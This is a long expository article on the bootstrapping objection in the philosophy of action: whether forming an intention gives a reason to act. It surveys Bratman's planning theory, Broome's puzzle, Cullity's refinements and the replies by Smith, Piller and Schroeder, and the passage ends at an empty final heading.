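# The bootstrapping objection: whether forming an intention gives a reason to act

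## Intentions, reasons and the requirements of rationality

The bootstrapping objection, in the philosophy of practical reason, holds that merely intending to do something cannot create a reason to do it where there was none, even though people who have made up their minds usually feel bound, in some way, to follow through. The Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman pressed the objection in his book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, and philosophers have argued ever since about what a decision does for the person who makes it, if it does not supply a reason.

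An example from Garrett Cullity's *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality* (2008) complicates the matter. A woman has to chair a meeting on Monday. She believes she has a decisive reason to skip Sunday's concert, because going would keep her from preparing properly. She decides to go anyway, but then is too lazy to book a ticket, and the concert sells out.

Cullity counts her as irrational twice over. Her decision was akratic, that is, contrary to her own judgement of what was best, and she then failed to carry it out. The second failure is puzzling because she judged that she should not be going, so her laziness, if anything, kept her from making a mistake. Yet she still went wrong in not booking. The bootstrapping objection is aimed at one natural explanation of this, that her decision gave her a reason to book, which she ignored.

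### Intentions and plans

Cullity defines a decision as the conscious forming of an intention. The intention remains afterwards as a state of being settled on doing something, and it guides further planning until the person carries it out or gives it up. It need not show in the person's behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. Heuer (2018) points out in *Reasons to Intend* that such an intention may come to nothing because plans change or people forget.

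Some philosophers, drawing on Elizabeth Anscombe's work, doubt that intention is a state of mind separate from action. On Michael Thompson's view, someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, however little progress they have made. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which requires no preparation. Most philosophers of action accept that intention is a mental state, and the debate over bootstrapping makes most sense on that assumption.

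Intending differs from wanting. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, observes that he could rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, even knowing that he cannot do both, but would be open to criticism if he intended both. He explains the difference by the fact that people use intentions to coordinate their own actions over time and to coordinate with one another. Intentions that cannot all succeed are no good for that purpose.

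Bratman developed his planning theory of intention at length in his 1987 book and summarised it in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). He begins the summary by asking why people form intentions for the future at all, instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. One reason he gives is that deliberation takes time and attention, which are often short at the moment of action, so it helps to decide in advance when there is more time to think. The other is coordination. A person's intentions let other people plan around what that person will do, and let the person plan their own other projects around it too.

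His example is a trip home. He intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening, but his plan is partial because it does not yet include a way of getting from the hotel to the airport. He therefore needs to find a means, and this determines which options are worth considering. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out before comparing it with anything else. He then chooses between a cab and a bus by weighing speed and convenience against cost. Suppose he settles on a cab at six. When he sees that it is six, he will normally try to take one, and until then he will normally not reopen the question of flying on Sunday. He can reopen it if something relevant changes, though when he should do so is a large question. If he constantly reconsidered his plans, they would not save him effort or help him coordinate.

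The example involves two demands on a person's plans. The plans should be consistent with one another and with the person's beliefs, and the person should decide how to carry them out in time to act.

Bratman holds that an intention bears on the choice of transport as a "framework reason" rather than as one more pro or con. His plan to meet his friend rules out the limousine, whereas a high fare would only count against it. On his account, the rational force of framework reasons rests on what the whole system of planning contributes to satisfying a person's rational desires, and he denies that prior intentions provide reasons for action in the basic way that desires and beliefs do. The label is slightly unfortunate, since a framework reason does not count in favour of an act in the ordinary way.

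Bratman's theory rests on claims about what limited minds need. In a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Elijah Millgram illustrates how a plan reduces what a person has to think about. His example is a student, Timna, who plans to study for two hours and so need not consider movies, the gym or an extra shift at the restaurant. Millgram also suspects that people plan less than Bratman supposes. Mobile phones have accustomed them to rearranging things almost by the minute, and such loose arrangements are hardly plans in Bratman's sense. This seems a fair comment on how often people plan, but it does not undermine Bratman's account of what they are doing when they plan.

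A person can aim at something without intending it in this demanding sense. Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. She knows the games are linked so that she cannot hit both. Trying for both is sensible because it improves her chance of hitting one, but intending to hit both would be inconsistent with what she believes. Bratman concludes that she does not intend to hit either target, although she is trying to hit each. Heuer notes the worry that the case may instead show that a person can rationally have inconsistent intentions. If Bratman is right, the demands of coherence apply to what people have settled on doing, and apply less strictly, or not at all, to what they are only trying to do.

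Cullity draws a related distinction between planning towards an end and planning from it. Someone who intends an end typically plans towards it, by arranging what will bring it about. Often she also plans from it, working out what to do next on the assumption that it will happen. Bratman plans towards his flight when he looks for a cab, and from it when he arranges for his wife to meet him on arrival. A person who is not confident of success may plan towards an end without planning from it.

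### Facts that favour an act

In everyday speech, a "reason" may be whatever moved someone to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in favour of introducing it. But suppose the minister is corrupt and acts because the tax will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That benefit explains what she did, but it gives her, as minister, no reason to do it. Philosophers call facts that favour an act normative reasons and the considerations for which a person acts motivating reasons. The question about intentions is whether they give normative reasons, since nobody doubts that a decision can explain why someone did something.

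A person can also be wrong about what reasons there are. In Cullity's example, a doctor convincingly tells a patient that a drug will cure him, when in fact it will kill him. There is no reason for the patient to take the drug, but all his evidence suggests that there is one, so it is rational for him to think so, and taking the drug makes sense from his point of view. Cullity admits that restricting the word "reason" to the facts is a stipulation, because ordinary usage does not clearly require it. He defends the restriction by arguing that the facts are what people care about when they deliberate. The doctor and the patient both want to know what the drug will do to the patient, not what they believe it will do.

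Other philosophers think that a fact wholly outside a person's view cannot bear on what she ought to do. In Judith Thomson's well-known test case, flipping a light switch at home will badly burn a neighbour through a coincidence nobody could foresee. Many people find it hard to accept that one ought not to flip the switch. Cullity's usage does not require anyone to blame the person who flips it, since it allows us to call her perfectly rational. It also distinguishes the reasons there are from a person's responses to them, and the bootstrapping argument depends on that distinction.

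A pro tanto reason has some weight, but other reasons may outweigh it. For example, that a joke is funny is a pro tanto reason to tell it, and that it will embarrass someone is a pro tanto reason not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* illustrates how these weights determine what a person may do. Suppose you have a job and receive two outside offers. On a standard view, you may stay if your reasons for staying are not weaker than your reasons for taking either offer. Your reasons for staying are then sufficient. If they outweigh the reasons for each offer, staying is the only thing you may do, and your reasons for it are conclusive (Cullity calls such reasons "decisive"). You can have sufficient reasons for several incompatible options, but only one of those options can have conclusive reasons in its favor.

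The claim that a decision gives a reason may be quite modest. Deciding to take a lethal drug might add a little weight in favour of taking it, while the danger of death still means that the person ought not to. The bootstrapping objection applies even to that little weight.

### Attitudes that fit together

Whether a person has reason to do something is a separate question from whether doing it, or intending to do it, would fit with her other attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) illustrates the difference with a woman who intends to drink a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of her contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. If she intends to mix the bottle's contents with tonic and drink the mixture, that intention fits with her other attitudes, but she has no reason to carry it out.

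In her case the gap results from a false belief, but it can also exist without one. A madman intends to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His intention to press the button is consistent with his end and with the facts, but he has no reason to press it unless reasons come simply from what a person most wants.

Outsiders can often judge this kind of coherence while knowing very little about you. To tell whether you are wise to aim at medical school, they would need to know your chances of succeeding, the cost, and whether you would enjoy being a doctor. But suppose you intend to go, believe that you must take the entrance exam to do so, and do not intend to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) explains that anyone can see something is wrong with that combination, without having a view on whether medicine is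 the career for you. The problem is how the attitudes fit together, as each might be unobjectionable on its own.

A rational requirement is a demand that a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of the merits of each one. Many philosophers also use "rational" to mean responding well to reasons, as when they call it irrational to stake one's life savings on a horse race. That use is legitimate, but the bootstrapping debate depends on separating whether a person's attitudes fit together from whether the person responds well to reasons, so "rational" here means coherent.

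The word "requirement" can also mislead. John Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, points out that requirements come from many sources. The law requires you to keep to the speed limit, and convention requires you to shake hands with your right hand. Each sets a standard of correctness, and one can always ask whether there is a reason to meet it. Broome thinks the same question is open for the requirements of rationality.

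The requirement at the centre of the debate is means-end coherence, which says that rationality requires you to intend whatever you believe you must intend in order to achieve an end you intend. Philosophers dispute its exact logical form, which matters a great deal. The words "must intend" limit the requirement in two ways. If you intend to go to Alaska and believe that flying would get you there, you can coherently have no intention to fly, since you may be planning to go by sea. And a dentist who intends to pull a tooth needs to intend to use her instruments, but she need not intend to cause pain, even if she believes she cannot pull the tooth without causing it, because the pain will come whether she intends it or not.

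Timing also matters. A new doctoral student who intends to get the degree need not yet intend to submit the final paperwork, because she may trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. But the woman who intends to go to the concert cannot put off intending to buy a ticket once the last ones are being sold.

With these qualifications in place, clear violations may be uncommon, as the legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz has noted. Millgram calls cases with exactly one way to an end, and no leeway, artificial and rare. Usually there is another route, some slack in the timetable, or a new consideration that makes the obvious means a bad idea. Millgram's complaint is a good reason not to mistake this one requirement for the whole of practical reasoning. But clear cases do occur, as with entrance exams and nearly sold-out concerts, and a few are enough to raise the difficulty.

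### Broome's puzzle

Broome states the difficulty at the start of his 2005 paper, a reply to Raz, and credits Bratman with describing it. He finds it incredible that you could give yourself a reason to pursue an end just by adopting it, since the end may be pointless, stupid or harmful. He says Raz, Bratman and the philosopher Jay Wallace agree with him about this. Yet Broome is equally sure that anyone who fails to intend what she believes is a necessary means to an end she intends is irrational. Forming intentions and then intending the means to them is a central part of how people manage their lives, and a person who could not do it would be badly off.

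The two convictions are awkward together because rationality and reasons seem so closely linked. When the concert-goer fails to book, we naturally look for the reason she has neglected. It cannot be the merits of the concert, which she herself thinks insufficient, or her decision, if decisions give no reasons. Yet she is irrational in a way she would not have been had she never decided to go. Broome's puzzle is how intentions can affect whether we are rational if they give us no reasons.

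## The bootstrapping argument

Broome's puzzle would disappear if intentions gave reasons after all. The bootstrapping argument is the main obstacle to this simple answer.

### From Bratman to Broome

Bratman introduced the problem in a 1981 article, "Intention and Means-End Reasoning", but not to refute anyone. According to Piller's *The Bootstrapping Objection* (2013), Bratman saw it as a difficulty that anyone who treats intentions as reasons has to contain, and he accepted some of its consequences. One was that a person can form an intention irrationally and then be rational in taking the means to it. He concluded that philosophers should stop equating rational action with action that fits all the relevant considerations.

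The 1981 article used an example about whether to meet Susan or Kathy. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman replaced it with one about what Walter Mondale should do in a political debate. The book discusses the problem for about four pages, and nearly everyone who has written on the subject since has returned to them.

Broome (2001) gave the objection its general form in *Are intentions reasons?*, where he argued that no intention is a reason to do what one intends. Verbeek, in *On the Normativity of Intentions*, notes that Broome named it the bootstrapping objection in Bratman's honour. Four years after Broome's paper, Raz took the conclusion for granted, and Broome replied that, in his view, Raz didn't need to argue for it. Smith (2015), in *One dogma of philosophy of action*, complains that philosophers now recite it like a catechism.

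Bratman's target was narrower than the one people now attribute to him. When he restated his case in 2009, in a passage that Smith quotes, he asked why anyone would suppose that an intention *in general* provides a further reason for the means, even when the agent formed it against her own judgement. One can agree that intentions do not do this in general and still think that some of them give reasons. Bratman has defended such a view, based on the value of governing oneself. Broome makes no such allowance, and writes that an intention to go to Paris does not count "one whit" in favour of going.

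(Epistemologists use the word "bootstrapping" for a different problem, in which someone supports a starting point by reasoning that already takes it for granted.)

### The argument in steps

The argument begins by supposing that intentions do give reasons, and derives a result that is hard to accept.

1. Suppose that intending to do something always gives a person a reason, of some weight, to do it.
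2. People sometimes intend acts that their other reasons do not support, either because they have no reason for the act or because they have more reason against it than for it.
3. Forming an intention can therefore give someone a reason she did not have before. If nothing counts against the act, or if the margin against it is smaller than the weight of the new reason, she now ought to do it, although this was not so before she formed the intention.
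4. Nobody can bring this about merely by forming an intention.
5. So it is false that intending to do something always gives a person a reason to do it.

Step 2 is hard to dispute, and step 3 follows if the weights of reasons simply add up. Most of the disagreement is about step 4, and philosophers mainly discuss cases in order to make it convincing. The word "merely" matters in step 4 because a decision can lead you to do something else that gives you a reason. If you decide to go to Paris and buy a nonrefundable ticket, going will then cost you less than it would have before, and that may be a reason to go. Broome can accept this, because the reason comes from the ticket.

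The conclusion is also weaker than the one Broome wants. It is that intentions do not always give reasons, while he holds that they never do. Someone could accept all five steps and still maintain that only sound intentions give reasons. To rule this out, one has to show that intentions fail to give reasons because of what an intention is, and not because of faults in particular intentions.

Bratman's version is about the means to an intended end, whereas the steps above are about the intended act itself. An example in White (2020), *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, suggests that either both versions succeed or neither does. White imagines deciding, for no good reason, to rotate the square tiles in his bathroom by 90 degrees. He would have to tear them up, turn them and fix them down again, and the floor would look and work exactly as before. If his decision gave him a reason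 to take each of these means, he would have reason to take all three. Since taking all three is rotating the tiles, his decision would also give him a reason to achieve its pointless end.

Broome gives a parallel argument about belief, in a later manuscript that Piller quotes. Suppose you have no evidence that carbon dioxide is poisonous but believe it anyway, and you also believe that if it is poisonous, emissions of it are harmful. If beliefs were reasons, these two beliefs would strengthen your case for thinking that emissions are harmful, and might make the case conclusive if your evidence alone fell just short. Broome finds this incredible, since you have learned nothing about carbon dioxide. He then simplifies the example. Everyone believes that if something is so, then it is so. If beliefs were reasons, combining this belief with any other belief you hold would make that other belief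 a reason for itself.

The parallel with belief helps explain why Broome finds it so odd to treat intentions as reasons, but it is not exact. Believing that carbon dioxide is poisonous has no effect on carbon dioxide, whereas a decision usually affects what the person goes on to do. It is therefore less obvious that a decision must leave her reasons unchanged.

### Akratic, idle, mistaken and evil decisions

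In Bratman's case, the agent decides on one end although his stable best judgement favours another. The concert-goer is in this position, because she thinks preparing for Monday's meeting matters more than the concert. Bratman's point is clearer if she thinks it matters only slightly more. If her decision gave her a further reason to book a ticket, booking might then become the better course, and she could answer the charge of weakness by citing the weak decision itself. But she herself regards the decision as ill-advised, and it is hard to see why she should count it in favour of the concert.

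This case depends partly on her low opinion of her own decision, but an example in Broome's 2001 essay does not. In it, you have no reason for or against some act, and you happen to decide to do it. If intentions are reasons, you now have a reason in favour, however weak, and none against, so you ought to do it. Broome thinks it implausible that simply deciding to do an optional act could make it one that you ought to do.

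Verbeek doubts that this is the best example for Broome's purpose, and the doubt seems reasonable. When nothing favours one option over another, people want a decision in order to settle the matter. Several philosophers who reject bootstrapping in other cases also think that intentions can break ties.

Broome's other example avoids this weakness. You are wondering whether to visit Paris, and the reasons weigh slightly against going. You miscalculate and decide to go, but soon discover the mistake, before you have invested anything in the decision. Broome says you should obviously change your mind. But if intentions were reasons, you would have a reason not to, and if the original balance was close enough, it would follow that you ought to stick to your decision.

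Made-up numbers can illustrate the argument, though nobody thinks reasons have exact weights. Suppose the reasons for going to Paris have a weight of 5, the reasons against have a weight of 6, and an intention to go would add 2 to the weight in favor.

| | For going | Against going | What you ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before you decide | 5 | 6 | Stay at home |
| After you mistakenly decide to go | 5 + 2 = 7 | 6 | Go |
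| After you discover the mistake, while you still intend to go | 5 + 2 = 7 | 6 | Go |
| After you give up the intention | 5 | 6 | Stay at home |

The verdict changes when you make the mistake, and it does not change back when you notice it, because the extra 2 comes from the intention, which you still have. So you ought to go to Paris only because you wrongly decided to. The last row is almost as strange. If you gave up the intention, you ought to stay at home, so the balance of reasons would support whichever choice you made.

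Giving intentions less weight does not solve the problem. If the reasons for an act have weight *f*, the reasons against it have weight *a*, and an intention to do it adds weight *w*, then a mistaken decision to act reverses the verdict whenever *a* is greater than *f* but less than *f* + *w*. If *f* is 5 and *w* is 2, this happens whenever *a* is between 5 and 7. If *w* is 0.1, the range shrinks to between 5 and 5.1, and it disappears only when *w* is zero.

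When you decide to go to Paris, you try to follow the balance of reasons and get it slightly wrong, as people often do. Your decision is not akratic, so the difficulty is not confined to people who act against their own judgement.

According to Verbeek, most authors rely on evil ends instead. His example is a man who intends to poison his rich uncle for the inheritance. If intentions gave reasons, the man would now have a new reason to poison his uncle. The example is a little unclear, because a reader might feel that the money was already some sort of reason. White's example is clearer. Carla is firmly committed to destroying an innocent man's reputation, but her commitment does not count in favour of spreading malicious rumours about him. White adds that she would still be irrational in a way if she kept the aim and repeatedly let opportunities pass. She could fix this by dropping the aim,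 which is what she should do.

Examples with evil ends produce the strongest reactions, but they may not be the most useful evidence. The reasons against poisoning an uncle are so strong that a small reason in favour would not change what the man ought to do, and people could easily overlook it. White considers a similar reply about the tiles, that the decision may give some reason to tear them up but the obvious case for abandoning the project distracts us from it. The Paris example is less open to this reply because the reasons on each side are nearly equal, so even a small additional reason would affect the verdict.

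### Cullity's refinements

Cullity makes the same point about small reasons with the example of a patient whose doctor wrongly told him that a lethal drug would cure him. The patient falsely believes that there is a reason to take the drug, and he decides to take it only because of this belief. If decisions are reasons, his decision makes the belief true.

A defender of the view can reply that this is harmless, since the danger of death still outweighs the new reason. Cullity responds by asking how strong the new reason is supposed to be. Suppose it has strength *s*, and the drug is made less and less dangerous, so that it causes debilitation instead of death, then pain, discomfort, annoyance, and finally irritation. At some point the reason against taking it will be weaker than *s*.

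In the version where the drug causes only this trivial harm and does no good, the patient has a decisive reason, before he decides, not to take it. He falsely believes that he has a decisive reason to take it, and he decides accordingly. His decision adds a reason of strength *s* to take the drug, which outweighs the reason against. He now has a decisive reason to take a useless and slightly irritating drug, and he has this reason because he wrongly believed he already had one.

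The patient, unlike someone who miscalculates about Paris, may have reasoned perfectly well, so poor reasoning is not essential to the problem.

Even so, a false belief that makes itself true is not always strange. A nervous speaker may give a better talk because she believes it will go well. Cullity therefore needs to explain why the patient's case is different, and he does so with an argument about what decisions respond to.

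Cullity holds that the reasons for and against an act are also the only reasons for and against deciding on it. The patient should decide whether to take the drug by considering its effects on his health, and those same effects make taking it a good or bad idea. His decision and his act are two responses to one set of reasons. In this case the reasons count against both, so his decision to take the drug is the wrong response. Cullity asks how a wrong response to those reasons could itself count in favour of the act.

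The worry is that a bad decision, one that goes against the existing reasons, would itself become a reason and so make the act correct when it would otherwise have been a mistake. He finds the name "bootstrapping" not entirely satisfactory because it suggests something lifting itself up, as though the bad decision turned itself into a good one.

Cullity then extends the argument to correct decisions. Suppose the drug would cure the patient, and this is his reason both for deciding to take it and for taking it. Deciding for that reason does not give him any more reason to take the drug. If the same reasons apply to decisions and acts, neither can add to the case for the other. The numbered argument lacked this step, which covers sound intentions as well as faulty ones.

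The argument depends on the claim that the reasons for deciding to do something are the same as the reasons for doing it. The claim has exceptions, such as Piller's example of someone who likes being able to say, honestly, "See you in Paris!", and who therefore has a reason to intend to go that has nothing to do with what Paris is like. Cullity's claim is more plausible for ordinary decisions, where people decide to do something because of what doing it will achieve.

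White reaches a similar conclusion by considering how people deliberate. A person choosing between two ends should be guided by the reasons for each. If those reasons depended partly on which end she intended, she could not compare the two properly without first knowing which she was going to choose. White concludes that an intention should be the result of deliberation, not an input to it.

White then applies this to the means. Whether an end is worth adopting depends on what it would take to achieve it, and a person should not adopt an end, however attractive, if there are decisive reasons against something she would have to do to achieve it. If intending the end strengthened her reasons for taking the means, then adopting the end could help make it worth adopting. So the reasons for the means must also be independent of the intention.

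This seems right about someone who is still making up her mind. It is less clearly right about someone who has decided and is only asking what to do next, since she could treat her decision as a new fact about her situation without having used it to reach the decision. But she cannot keep the question of what to do next separate for long from the question of whether to pursue the end. If she begins to doubt whether the end was worth adopting and goes over the reasons again, counting her intention in its favour would be exactly what White objects to.

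### Conclusions of different strength

Philosophers can draw at least three conclusions from this. The most modest is that intentions are never conclusive reasons, so intending to do something never settles by itself that one ought to do it. Evil ends are enough to show that intentions are not conclusive reasons simply because they are intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who intends to stay in power and believes that this requires intending to kill a rival. It is implausible that this person ought, for that reason, to intend the killing. Defenders of intention-based reasons, such as Mark Schroeder, can still say that the intention gives a slight reason, which the rival's life vastly outweighs.

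Broome concludes that intentions are never reasons. Smith observes that philosophers usually understand the objection this way, as excluding even a minor reason among many. To support this conclusion, they need close cases, in which any additional weight would change the verdict. The Paris example and the weakened drug are close in this sense, and so is the akratic decision if the margin is small. In all of these cases the agent ought not to have made the decision, so they most directly show that a *wrong* decision adds no reason to act. Smith and Piller both resist extending that result to every intention.

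Broome's example of deciding for no reason involves no mistake, so it would extend the conclusion to at least some faultless intentions, but people's judgements are less settled about it than about the other examples. *Are Intentions Reasons?* (Brunero 2007) argues that an objection to treating intentions as reasons also defeats the more popular view that they are reasons only in ties. Brunero's *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection* develops a new version of the bootstrapping argument against both views. Without such an argument, the general conclusion depends heavily on Cullity's claim that decisions and acts answer to the same reasons.

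Cullity accepts that the decisions of groups are sometimes reasons to act. When a joint action will seriously affect many people who disagree about it, and there is time to discuss it, fairness often requires them to decide together by an inclusive and impartial procedure, and to respect the result by doing what they decided. Suppose they follow such a procedure and choose the worse of two plans. They ought to have chosen the other plan, but their decision still gives them a reason to carry out the one they chose.

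Broome could accept this, since he was writing about the intentions of a single person. But Cullity thinks it shows how to state the lesson of the bootstrapping argument accurately. The group can defend its plan by pointing to the fairness of respecting the outcome as well as to its decision, and that fairness did not depend on which plan it chose. He concludes that a decision can never be the whole of a reason, and can count in favour of an act only where there is some further reason for doing what one has decided.

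This allows a person's decisions to matter when something else, such as an arrangement with a friend, makes them important. But Cullity describes nothing like this in the concert-goer's case. Nobody is expecting her at the concert, as far as we know, and she has no ticket to waste because she never booked.

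## Defences of the view that intentions give reasons

Most defences start from the fact that the clearest examples of bootstrapping involve decisions the person ought not to have made. Smith argues that philosophers should suspend judgement about whether intentions formed through reasonably sound deliberation give reasons, because nobody has shown that they don't. He does not try to prove that intentions are reasons, and his argument needs only one important class of intentions that escapes the objection.

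### Defective intentions

Smith compares akratic agency to a tuba that has fallen down the stairs. We can learn little from its honking about how working tubas sound. Similarly, if an akratic intention gives no reason to act, the natural explanation is that it is akratic. Smith finds it bizarre to explain the failure instead by the fact that it is an intention.

Smith treats evil intentions in much the same way, though he first argues that there are sometimes reasons to act wrongly. Someone who is morally required to rush a gunman still has a strong reason to run away, which is partly why we admire the person who doesn't. That person does have a reason to run, but it comes from the danger and not from any intention. Smith's main point is that even if an ideologue's intention to commit genocide gives him no reason to commit it, a well-considered intention to help the global poor might still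 give a reason to help them.

Broome's Paris example is harder to dismiss, because the person who miscalculates may otherwise be rational. Smith replies that discovering the mistake gives you a reason to abandon the decision and think again, and that this reason is much stronger than any reason the decision gave you to go. So although the earlier figures favour going by 7 to 6, you ought to reopen the question, which means giving up the intention and the extra weight that came with it. A defender of intention-based reasons can therefore agree with Broome that you should change your mind.

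Smith thinks there can be a reason to reopen the question even if you have not noticed the mistake, and even if your decision happens to be right. He imagines deciding while drunk to go to France, because he thinks he will become best friends with the singer Serge Gainsbourg and therefore a famous racing driver. He does not know that flights are cheap and that his real friends are all there. He still ought to drop the intention and decide again when he is sober.

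This reply works best when there is time to reconsider. If the train is about to leave, a reason to think again is not much use, and the mistaken decision might still tip the balance towards getting on. Smith also says that one ought to disregard any reason that comes from a badly formed intention, which would cover this case, but he offers less support for this stronger claim.

Smith also does not want every slip to disqualify a decision from giving a reason. Suppose that 51 per cent of the weight of reasons is against going to France, but a small error leads someone to believe that 50.1 per cent is in favour. This person has reasoned fairly well. Smith thinks it is no longer obvious that the person's decision leaves the balance of reasons unchanged, and that Broome's supporters can oppose his intuition only with one of their own.

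Piller reaches a similar position from the general principle that if you put irrationality in, you will not get rationality out. He imagines an unsuccessful philosopher who believes, against mounting evidence, that he is better than average, and infers that his luck will change. Nothing is wrong with the inference, but the conclusion is no more reasonable than the belief behind it. This does not show that beliefs never support other beliefs. Piller says that we can likewise exclude irrational intentions as reasons without excluding all intentions.

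He considers a possible exception. Someone who pointlessly goes a whole day without drinking still has a reason to drink, even though a silly decision caused her thirst. But thirst is a state to get rid of, and drinking gets rid of it. The way to get rid of a silly intention is to give it up, not to carry it out.

Cullity's misinformed patient is a problem for both Smith and Piller, because it is hard to find a fault in his decision. If the decision gives him a reason, then perhaps he ought to take the useless drug. If it gives him no reason because it rests on a false belief, then even a blameless false belief can stop a decision from giving a reason. Smith says it is unclear whether blameless false beliefs require someone to reopen a question, and warns that if all errors did, bootstrapping could lose its philosophical interest.

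Piller leaves open whether an acceptable attitude is one that fits the person's other attitudes or one that fits the facts. He is also attracted to the view that all reasons depend on a person's attitudes. If they do, it is not so strange that the patient has a reason to take the drug. Someone who thinks reasons are facts about what is worth doing cannot answer Cullity in this way.

### Reasons out of nothing

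Broome asks how you could create a reason for yourself out of nothing. Smith calls this the "wizardry argument" and replies that other attitudes create reasons in a similar way. If you love someone, you have a reason to treat her differently from other people, even if somebody else would be a better candidate for your love. If you stop loving her, you lose that reason. Someone who values counting blades of grass has some reason to count them, and other people have some reason to let him. But being able to afford to do something gives you no reason to do it. Smith asks critics for an argument that intending to do something is more like being able to afford it than like valuing it.

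Piller distinguishes facts about what counts as a reason from the facts that are reasons. Someone can give you a reason not to drink something by poisoning it, but they can't decide whether its being poisonous counts against drinking it. Likewise, if intentions are reasons, a person who makes a decision gives herself a reason by forming an intention, but she does not make it true that intentions count as reasons. Promising works the same way on most accounts, and few people find it mysterious.

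This is a good answer to the complaint about creating something from nothing. But neither it nor Broome's rhetorical question settles whether intentions are among the things that count.

Piller also disputes Broome's parallel argument about belief. He replies that whether a mere belief can add to your evidence depends on what evidence is. If your evidence consists only of what you know, a mere belief cannot add to it, but this follows from the definition and needs no argument about bootstrapping. If your evidence also includes beliefs that make a conclusion more probable, a new belief can add to it. For example, if you already think a team heavily beats opponents who lack confidence, and you come to believe that its next opponents lack confidence, you will feel some pressure to expect a big win.

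Broome's sharper charge was that every belief would become a reason for itself. Here Piller turns to Bayesian probability, on which one thing is a reason to believe another if it makes the other more probable. Smoke, for example, is a reason to believe that there is a fire. When someone's confidence that there is smoke (S) changes, a rule that Richard Jeffrey devised gives her new confidence that there is a fire (F):

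new P(F) = P(F given S) × new P(S) + P(F given not-S) × new P(not-S)

Suppose someone thinks that a fire is 80 per cent likely if there is smoke and 10 per cent likely if there isn't. If her confidence that there is smoke rises from 20 to 90 per cent, her confidence that there is a fire rises from 24 to 73 per cent. If a single proposition, p, replaces both smoke and fire, the probability of p given p is 1 and given not-p is 0, so the same calculation gives new P(p) = new P(p). Believing p does not make p any more probable than she already takes it to be. Beliefs can therefore be reasons for other beliefs without being reasons for themselves.

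The calculation does not carry over to intentions. If an intention to go to Paris is a reason to go, and reasons to go are also reasons to intend to go, then the intention is a reason for itself. Defenders of intention-based reasons must avoid this result, most obviously by denying that the same reasons bear on both deciding and acting.

### Whether sound decisions add anything

Cullity relies on that claim to extend the bootstrapping argument to sound decisions. Smith mentions Cullity among those who state the objection but does not discuss this argument, and his comparison with love does not answer it. Deciding to go to Paris is a conclusion about whether to go, whereas loving someone is not a conclusion about whether to treat her specially, so it is harder to see what the decision could add to the considerations that led to it.

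Some philosophers, including Morauta (2010) in *In Defence of State-Based Reasons to Intend*, argue that there are reasons to intend an act that are not reasons to do it. The pleasure of being able to say "See you in Paris!", Piller's example, may be one. If Morauta is right, Cullity's claim that the same reasons apply to both does not hold in general. But even if that pleasure is a good reason to intend to go, Smith still needs an argument that the intention, once you have it, counts in favour of going.

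In *The Primacy of the Practical*, Brunero defends a view closer to Cullity's. He derives reasons to intend an act from reasons to do it, just as reasons for a means derive from reasons for an end. Intending to see a dentist usually helps you get there, so your reasons to go are also reasons to intend to go. On this account, the merits of an ordinary decision come from the act, so treating the decision as a further reason to act would count those merits twice.

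Piller anticipates the worry about double-counting and says that it is not peculiar to intentions. If a holiday is good because it is cheap and relaxing, we can say that its goodness counts in favour of it, as long as we don't add its goodness to those two advantages as a third. This is fair, but if we treat intentions in the same way, a person has exactly as much reason to act after a sound decision as she had before, which is most of what Cullity wanted to establish.

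### Very weak reasons

Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, a reply to Raz, questions the examples with bad ends more directly. He distrusts the seemingly obvious judgement that an aspiring axe-murderer has no reason to practise his swing. He also distrusts the judgement that someone who aims to count the blades of grass on the White House lawn has no reason to seek security clearance, though this seems right too. People usually mention reasons to help someone decide what to do, so when a speaker says there is a reason for an act, listeners assume it is worth taking into account. They assume this even more readily if she does not say what the reason is, because almost any act has some weak consideration in its favour and there would be little point in reporting that.

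He tests the idea on the claim that you have a reason to eat your car. The claim sounds false, but slightly less crazy once he explains that the car contains your recommended daily amount of iron. It sounds a little better still when he adds that this is about as poor as reasons get, and that it would be irrational even to consider eating the car. Perhaps the axe-murderer has a reason to practise in the same sense, and we overlook it because the reasons against are overwhelming.

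Schroeder also suggests how a bad end could leave a reason with almost no weight. Seeing Tom leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and run off gives you a reason to believe that he stole it. Learning that Tom has an identical twin weakens this reason but does not eliminate it, since learning of a third identical brother would weaken it further. If you then notice a film crew and hear the director call for another take, you seem to have no reason left, but Schroeder thinks you may still have an extremely weak one. The wickedness of an end might similarly weaken the reason to take the means until nobody would notice it.

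This helps more with axe-murder than with Broome's trip to Paris, where even a slight additional reason could change what you ought to do. Schroeder could say that your miscalculation leaves the intention with almost no weight. But a reason that weak does not explain what is wrong with the concert-goer. She already thinks the case against going is stronger, and a tiny reason to book a ticket would not change her mind. People ignore outweighed reasons, such as the reason to eat their car, all the time without being irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly points out that reasons to be coherent can be outweighed, whereas someone who intends an end and refuses to intend what she believes is a necessary means always seems to violate a requirement.

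Schroeder does use the weak reason to explain a difference between the concert-goer's two ways of avoiding irrationality, booking a ticket and giving up the concert. Booking seems to satisfy the demand on her, while giving up the concert only escapes it, much as getting a friend to release you from a promise is not a way of keeping it. If her end gives her a reason to book, this explains the difference, but the reason is too weak to explain why she is irrational to ignore it. Schroeder believes that reasons depend on desires, and says he does not really know what to think about ends if they are intentions.

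### What willing an end involves

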